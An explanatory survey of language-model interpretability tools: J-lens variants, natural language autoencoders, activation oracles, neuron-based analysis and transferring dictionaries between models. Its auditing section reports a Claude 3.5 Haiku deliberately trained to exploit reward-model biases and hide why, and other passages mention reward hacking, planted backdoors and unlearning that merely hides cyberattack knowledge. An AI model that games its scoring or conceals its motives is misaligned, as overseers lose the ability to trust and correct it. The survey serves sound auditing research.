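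Gurnee and Sofroniew's group tried two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers find the direction that best separates activations at the end of these passages from activations before other words. This method recovers "blackmail" as a whole word, but it takes a few hundred runs of the model per word and sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The oracle lens uses another model, trained to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activation, and requires training two extra models in all. On the blackmail transcript it produced "blackmail him by revealing". It explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that evens out the directions.

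In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. The group could not tell whether these layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* offers evidence that the lens is at least partly responsible. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens simplifies this backward calculation without changing how the model runs. It treats the rescaling factor in each layer as a constant, replaces the curved response of each neuron with a straight line, and splits credit evenly between two quantities that a layer multiplies together.

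For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. On 30 multi-step questions, removing R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing J-lens directions for nearly all the models tested, so the earlier readouts are more than loose associations. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Most concepts eventually appear in the J-lens too, so the R-lens is mainly useful for finding when a concept first appears.

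In October 2026, Anthropic announced the J++ lens, which also deals with noisy positions in the fitting texts. The method sorts activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each, and learns a weight for each cluster. In practice, the weighting mostly discards clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. In its developers' tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor. It still has one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more compute.

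### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked Nanda to write a public review of the J-lens paper. He accepted its main scientific claim, that models have a "cognitive space" where they store intermediate results while processing a token, and agreed that the J-lens reads this space better than the logit lens does. He was only somewhat persuaded that the J-lens is useful in practice, and he offered no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

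Nanda was most impressed by the experiments that changed intermediate concepts. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model can use "France" as an intermediate step, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Alternatively, the directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so similar that changing one directly changes the other. In that case, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the country. In the middle layers of Anthropic's models, swapping the intermediate concept worked much better. The evidence was less clear when Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the core experiments on the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, because the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

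Nanda doubts that a model's concepts correspond one-to-one to tokens, so he expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to produce many false positives. He trusts it less for interventions than for reading activations, because intervening on an inexact direction removes only part of the concept and also disturbs other things. He also sees a flaw in experiments that suppress a word's direction and then let the model write freely. The intervention may simply stop the model from writing that word, which then changes everything it writes afterwards.

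He therefore recommends the J-lens for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour and considers it roughly as useful as SAEs, but easier to make. He notes that in Anthropic's trial with automated auditing agents, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings. It did much worse on cases of unexpected language switching and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. He suspects that single tokens such as "reward" are too ambiguous to identify reward hacking.

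### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of English. An NLA can produce a statement such as "the user's first language is probably Russian", where a lens could at best list "Russian" and "language".

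It has two modules, and both begin as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it. The activation reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstruct(describe(*h*))‖²

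A verbalizer that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense, so training begins with a summarisation task. The researchers cut texts at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. After this warm start, the NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in activations.

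In the second stage, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller errors. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations by ordinary regression. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from readable text. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

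The loss does not require the text to mean what it seems to mean, so the two modules could develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text that reconstructed activations increasingly well. To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The explained variance fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

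NLA descriptions have led to a discovery that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

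Researchers can also use the descriptions to change a model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

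Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to misbehave. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

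The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the target, and depending on the condition it could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search engine for the training data. It succeeded if its report went beyond noticing the preference for chocolate and established that the target had learned that these preferences are biases of reward models.

Agents with an NLA could identify this cause without access to the training data, but baselines without one did not do so reliably. NLAs also improved results for agents that could search all the training data. When agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. Their features revealed individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. NLAs did not significantly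 increase the number of individual habits agents found.

The comparison with SAEs needs care because the NLA's two modules started as copies of the target, which had been trained on the invented documents. The group trained both tools on general text without those documents, but the verbalizer may still have drawn on what the target had learned from them as well as on the activation. This could be an advantage in an audit, because an investigator training an NLA always has the target's weights. But it makes the result weaker evidence about what any particular activation contained. The output also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only specific biases.

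### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" It is trained on activations paired with questions and correct answers, which researchers can get by planting a fact in the prompt, such as an instruction to discuss quantum mechanics, and then asking about the reply. An NLA can be trained without such answers, but researchers can't direct it to a particular topic. They can ask an oracle specific questions, though it has to generalise from the narrow range of facts they know how to label.

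An oracle's answer can also come from the question itself. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say yes because the question makes this seem plausible. An NLA that mentions Russian without being asked is better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles whose scores shifted by up to ten percentage points when they simply reworded a question. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The group had trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better training might reduce both problems.

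They also tried turning NLA verbalizers into oracles. These did better than oracles trained directly from Opus 4.6, but more NLA training did not consistently improve them. Preparing the model by training it to reproduce the words just before the activation took less compute and often worked about as well.

### Confabulation

NLA descriptions usually match the theme of a text but often contain false details, which researchers call confabulation. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real chronicle of the period that the text never named. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject.

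Their main practical check is whether claims repeat across tokens. They produced descriptions for the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often each claim in the final description also appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. But neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context, so their descriptions are not independent evidence, and the verbalizer could make the same mistake at each of them. They also validated the check only on claims about the text. Whether a model "suspects a trap" cannot be looked up there, so extending the result to claims about the model's reasoning remains an assumption.

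The reconstructor is only a weak check on whether a description is true. On average, deleting true claims from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but individual cases were too noisy to rely on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this is a problem in principle, because good reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to identify the activation, and a false description can be sufficient too. Suppose a verbalizer mentioned King Jungjong whenever a text concerned Korean history. The reconstructor would learn to associate the name with Korean history and rebuild the activation well, whether or not the king appeared in the text. Researchers can test attribution graphs more directly, by intervening on the Texas feature and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts.

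*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures whether each claim is grounded, meaning that removing it makes reconstruction worse, and separately whether it is true. The King Jungjong claim would be grounded but false, so including it would improve an NLA's reconstruction score.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose changing the training. An ordinary reconstructor makes one best guess, and the reward depends only on how far off it is. For example, one description might fit activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or +2 otherwise. The best guess is 0 in both cases, and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward even though they convey quite different information. Their Flow-NLA instead learns the whole range of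 activations that fit a description. On the open-weight Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the usefulness gained from ordinary training while slowing the growth of confabulation and bad writing. In the original Claude experiments, by contrast, the rate of false claims was already substantial but stayed roughly flat during training.

### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built auditing tasks with known answers. An NLA had to reveal knowledge the model held but did not state, show whether a hint had misled the model, or expose something the model had made up without saying so. Performance on every task improved early in training, but on some tasks it worsened with long training. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. Letting the NLA use several layers and positions, together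 with changes to reduce false claims, improved the results. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper, so this evaluation is not fully independent.

Injecting a chosen concept into the activations also provides a known answer to check against. In a forum comment, Viswanath reported that an NLA named the injected concept and produced no false positives in four control conditions, including random directions and wrong labels. The NLA could read concepts inside and outside the J-space, while the model itself reported only those inside. But an injected vector is probably a much cleaner signal than a model's own suspicion or plan, and Viswanath said the next step was to test natural activations.

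*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, and that refitting it on 150 texts instead of 30 barely helped. Part of this result is unsurprising, since the J-lens also predicted the next token badly on Claude, but it also did worse than the logit lens on a task designed to favour it. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Gurnee and Sofroniew's group had left open whether small models have a comparable workspace.

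A reader of Nanda's review tested a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour on new data, against 0.690 for a simple method based on word frequencies in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance, so the test did not show that the lens was better than the simple method at this task.

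### Choosing a tool

| Tool | Preparation for a new model | Output | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Ranked tokens | A quick look at late layers |
| J-lens, R-lens or J++ lens | One matrix per layer, from a small set of texts | Ranked tokens | Intermediate steps, and screening many transcripts |
| Activation oracle | Training on questions with known answers | An answer | A specific question about an activation |
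| NLA | Warm start and reinforcement learning for two language models | A few paragraphs | Unexplained behaviour in a short passage |

An NLA needs much more compute than a J-lens. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement-learning stage of an NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Each description then takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reading a J-lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

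An investigator with thousands of transcripts could run a J-lens on all of them and use an NLA only around the tokens where something unexpected appears. Neither output alone establishes a cause. In one case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, even though a rigged calculator had returned 492. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which showed that the model drew on both numbers but more strongly on the one it had computed.

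## Using the model's own neurons instead of a trained dictionary

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and NLAs are extra networks trained to approximate a model, and they all leave part of its activations unexplained. The neurons in a model's MLP blocks need no further training, and their contributions add up to each block's output. Most researchers stopped working with neurons because so many looked polysemantic. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that abandoning them was a mistake, at least for recent language models.

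### What a gated neuron computes

A gated neuron has three lists of weights. Two of them, *g* and *u*, read the residual stream *x* (after the usual rescaling), and the third, *w*, is what the neuron writes:

*a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*)

added to the stream = *a* × *w*

SiLU(*z*) is *z* ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the neuron usually has little effect unless *g*·*x* is positive. Researchers say the gate is open when *g*·*x* is positive. The factor *u*·*x* can have either sign, so the neuron can add or subtract a multiple of *w*. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and often interpret them separately.

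The neuron's output vector *w* is the same for every text, so a neuron that fires on many different inputs always changes the residual stream along the same line. Only the size and sign of the change vary.

### The "John" neuron

The same neuron can therefore seem to have several unrelated meanings or a single clear one, depending on whether a researcher examines what makes it fire or which words it makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It fires and makes the word "John" more likely on both a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems polysemantic if a researcher looks only at when it fires, because the two subjects are unrelated. An automated description of when it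 activates does not mention John.

The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron's gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron writes −*w*. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this works.

| Prompt | *g*·*x* | *u*·*x* | Activation *a* | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password cracker | 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Pushes strongly towards "John" |
| Fourth Gospel | 4 | −1.5 | −5.9 | Pushes strongly towards "John" |
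| Something unrelated | −3 | −2 | +0.3 | Hardly any |

Someone who looked up the words that +*w* promotes would get the neuron backwards.

Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to find which words each neuron's output vector promotes, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. An output vector also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons at different depths.

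Researchers have found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so they have to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. However, the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure depends on the J-lens, which can only express concepts as single tokens. If an output vector also carries something that no single token can express, the neuron could count as clean when it is not. The figure also does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input; the John neuron, for example, responds to two.

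### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

The dispute became widely known in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence while at OpenAI. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both, according to a Newsroom America article (2026) based on his interview with MIT Technology Review. If so, it should also respond to V shapes on other objects. Without a prediction like this, the explanation is hard to distinguish from a similarity noticed afterwards, since almost any two images share some shape.

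Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the same model in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with this pattern.

His alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one concept and gradually extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence than finding a common theme at the end, because researchers can compare each extension with what the neuron detected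 before.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that people had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of the retrained model were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller models used broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

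This differs from the toy models of superposition, where small networks represented five features in two dimensions. One possible reason is that the toy features were artificial and had no broader category to merge into, whereas "car" is a useful substitute for a dozen specific cars. But the retrained model is an image classifier, so its success does not show what language models do.

### How Cammarata arrived at 90%

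For language models, the essay relies on what Cammarata calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Work from 2023 found neurons much less interpretable. In the one-layer model that Bricken's group studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

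These figures come from different models and methods, so the increase does not measure how much neurons have improved. The 90% also depends on what the auditor counts as one job. For instance, closely related idioms in two languages could count as one job or two, and Cammarata acknowledges that such choices change the result.

It also changes with how weak activations are treated. A neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related subjects. Counting only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons in the samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He notes that these samples were relatively small.

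The auditing tool also made mistakes. It judged each activation from the preceding text, so it marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". Correcting this error raises the share of clean neurons. But an auditor who checks only the apparent exceptions will tend to find errors whose correction favours the hypothesis, because the neurons that passed don't get the same scrutiny. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announces a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

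### Goodfire's tests on Qwen3.6

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3%.

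Next they looked at what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons caused individual activations and which later neurons used the result, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had several, and one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

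This analysis is a stricter test than asking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. Tigges's group also included random directions as baselines, which is important because random directions came surprisingly close to trained ones on some tests of SAEs.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each, which the group tested in several ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
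- The judge simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the group estimated was repairable.
- A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy alternative, as it was for SAE labels. The simulation is a harder test because the judge has to predict how strongly the neuron fires and the replacement has to work inside the model, but the simulation covers only strong activations. Writing text that activates a neuron very strongly shows that the description includes something the neuron responds to, but reveals little about what the description omits.

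### Which texts, and how many neurons

The results also depend on which texts the researchers used. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation is valuable if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where safety problems are most likely to appear. The author calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron could have a rare mode that doesn't appear in ordinary text but still matters when someone attacks the model.

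inneratom-ai tested the sparsity result on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, the author measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (ordinary models without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token went up:

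| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's 7.8% also excludes the neurons in Qwen3.6's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges's group left all of those neurons in place. When inneratom-ai included them, it found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%.

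The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends to that expert, which may already be similar. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

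Individual neurons could still be easy to interpret. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had one clear function, but nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only about 235 active features per token, although its error was far higher. Explaining one answer should require fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing circuits.

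### Detecting and steering with neurons

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work on open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. Nobody had to label examples or train a classifier.

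The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To steer the model, the researchers added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which worked about as well as trained methods.

The John neuron suggests why steering might be easier than detection. Steering the model to say "John" requires only the neuron's output vector, so it doesn't matter that many different inputs activate the neuron. But using the neuron to detect questions about the Gospels would produce false alarms on text about password crackers. A trained probe can combine many neurons and learn to ignore such cases.

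*Neuron Persona Library* shows how much a single output vector can do. Its creators steered Qwen3-8B with each of its 442,368 neurons, in both directions, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7, it said that it was a smallpox virus. The amount added to the stream *h* was

*h* → *h* ± α × *r* × (*w* ÷ ‖*w*‖)

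where *r* is the typical length of the stream at that layer and α starts at 1.25. The added vector could thus be longer than the stream itself. If the reply was incoherent, the creators tried again with a smaller α, down to 0.5.

Such large pushes show what a direction can make the model do, which may differ from what the neuron usually does. The results were also somewhat unstable. Changing only how the prompts were batched altered about a third of the replies to strong pushes, though 536 of 580 clear personas persisted in a rerun with three batch layouts. The experiment used a single question, and Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels without a human check.

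Neurons are also convenient for seeing what further training changed, because researchers can compare each neuron in the new model with the same one in the original. Shone and Dunlap did this for models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems, such as a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger). They found that further training mostly reused functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

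They then examined public models that had gone through "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some apparently worked rather like a backdoor, so the model still had the facts but did not use them. This is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can try to recover the knowledge.

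### What remains of superposition

Other researchers' reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from enthusiasm to dismissal. According to the Newsroom America article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals are understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

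The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, paid particular attention to Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. The work therefore has commercial value to Goodfire, which is a reason to want independent replications.

The earlier evidence from language models does not depend on the cat-and-car neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found superposition in early layers, including the "social security" neurons, but what appeared to be dedicated neurons in middle layers. An average over all layers could hide this difference. Researchers would need to re-examine the "social security" result separately, preferably in larger models.

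*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another old image model, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This conflicts with Cammarata's work on InceptionV1, though the results of that work suggest that architecture could account for some of the disagreement. Researchers can't infer from either model how interpretable a new model's neurons will be.

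Superposition is also only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Showing that most neurons each represent one concept would therefore remove a popular reason for believing in superposition without disproving it. It would even imply some overlap in the residual stream. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, all writing to a stream with a few thousand dimensions. If even a tenth of them write distinct concepts, those directions cannot all be perpendicular, so an SAE trained on the stream could still help separate them.

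### Neurons in a new open-weight model

Using neurons avoids one of the main obstacles to transfer, the work of training a new dictionary. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model already has all its neurons, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. The method of measuring activations and reading output vectors also carries over easily, as inneratom-ai's 23 models show.

The descriptions do not carry over in the same way. There is no reason to expect neuron 2760 in layer 28 of another model to concern the name John, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Researchers have to describe each unrelated model's neurons from scratch, which is a large job even for AI agents when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that the old descriptions are a good starting point for a further-trained version of the same model.

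Researchers must test whether the neurons are as clean as in Qwen for each model, on the kinds of text they care about. They also need other tools to study attention, because MLP neurons show what a block adds at one position but not why an attention head copied information from another position.

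## Carrying the tools to another open-weight language model

A downloaded model includes its neurons, but someone has to fit a dictionary, lens or NLA to it. A tool fitted to one model usually gives meaningless results on another. A researcher with a new open-weight model has four options, listed roughly from least to most work: reuse a tool from a closely related model, align the new model with one that already has a labelled dictionary, attach the new model to a dictionary that several models share, or fit new tools from scratch.

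### Why a trained tool does not fit another model

The earlier dictionary has three entries: "French" at (1, 0), "mentions a dog" at (0, 1) and "program code" at (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose a second model behaves identically to the first, but its residual stream is rotated by a quarter turn, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). A French sentence with the activation (2, 0) in the first model has (0, 2) in the second. The old dictionary rebuilds (0, 2) perfectly but labels it "mentions a dog". A French sentence about a dog has the activation (2, 3) in the first model and (−3, 2) in the second. The dictionary now gives "mentions a dog" a strength of 2 and "program code" 0.2, and rebuilds the activation as (−0.12, 1.84), which misses most of it.

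Besides the rotation and width of their streams, real models differ in the size of their activations, their tokenizers and their number of layers. Among the four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters that Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) studied in *SharedSAE*, the typical length of an activation differed by three orders of magnitude, so a threshold learned on one model could be far too high or too low for another. Different tokenizers split the same text at different places, so a token in one model may have no counterpart in another. Layer numbers do not correspond either, because layer 20 is near the end of a 26-layer model but less than two-thirds of the way through a 32-layer one.

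### Reusing a dictionary after further training

None of these obstacles applies between a base model and a chat model further trained from it. The two have the same width, tokenizer and layers, and the chat model's training starts from the base model's coordinates.

SAE dictionaries often carry over with some loss. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on that model explained 69.2% of the variance with 101 active entries per token, while one trained on the base model explained 60.9% with 126. Loss recovered was nearly the same for both (99.0% and 98.9%), so reporting only that measure would have hidden the decline.

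These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, which occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The base dictionary reconstructed these so badly that their errors would have dominated the averages. Training it on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations solved this and gave results comparable to an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. But the base dictionary did not transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

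McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) adopted this approach for *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's tools for the Gemma 3 models. They started each chat dictionary from the corresponding base dictionary and continued training on the chat models' replies to real users' prompts. This also makes it easier to compare an entry before and after chat training.

Reusing a base model's dictionaries works for at least one less conventional model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. At five of the six depths tested, inserting the base model's dictionaries into the instruction-tuned model had almost the same effect as inserting that model's own. The base dictionary failed to transfer only at the deepest layer.

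Researchers can also deliberately keep a dictionary fixed to measure what further training changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with Gemma 3 1B, and argues that because the dictionary stayed the same, any change in the features must reflect a real change in the model. Such a change does show that the activations changed, but the features' labels may no longer apply, since an entry may respond to unfamiliar activations for a new reason. High reconstruction error on the further-trained model would be a useful warning sign.

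A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both versions, with two directions per entry, so that it favours neither version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examine such dictionaries in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The sparsity penalty can give an entry a direction only in the chat model even when both models have the concept, so such an entry may not be a concept that chat training created.

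Some tools transfer because they don't use a model's internal coordinates. In *jspace lenses*, solarkyle describes a classifier that predicts when a model's answer is wrong from ten summary measures of J-lens readouts. The classifier was trained on the smallest of several Gemma 4 models and reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the others without retraining. Each model still needed its own J-lens, and each measure had to be rescaled to the new model's usual range.

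### Aligning two models

For unrelated models, a researcher can try to learn how one model's coordinates correspond to the other's. The simplest method runs the same text through both models and fits a matrix *A* and an offset *b* so that

activation in model 2 ≈ *A* × (activation in model 1) + *b*

In the rotated example, *A* would be the quarter turn, and applying it to the three directions would make the old dictionary work again. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used such maps in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* to move SAE weights between models of different sizes. Initializing a larger model's SAE with weights transferred from a smaller model's could halve the compute needed to train it. Probes and steering vectors also kept most of their performance when transferred, though some kinds of features transferred better than others.

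Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) skip the new SAE altogether. Their method, *Atlas-Alignment*, connects a new model directly to a dictionary that already has labels, in this case one for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They run half a million passages through both models. Because the tokens don't match, they keep only the highest value that each number reaches in a passage. This gives a table *S* for the new model and a table *C* for the Gemma entries, with one row per passage in each. They then look for the matrix *T* that minimises

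‖*S* − *C T*ᵀ‖²

among matrices whose rows have length one and are perpendicular to each other. This restriction, known as orthogonal Procrustes, roughly limits *T* to rotating and reflecting. The column of *T* that belongs to Gemma's "chess" entry is then a direction *s* for chess in the new model. To steer with it, they add a multiple and restore the original length:

*h* → (*h* + λ*s*) × ‖*h*‖ ÷ ‖*h* + λ*s*‖

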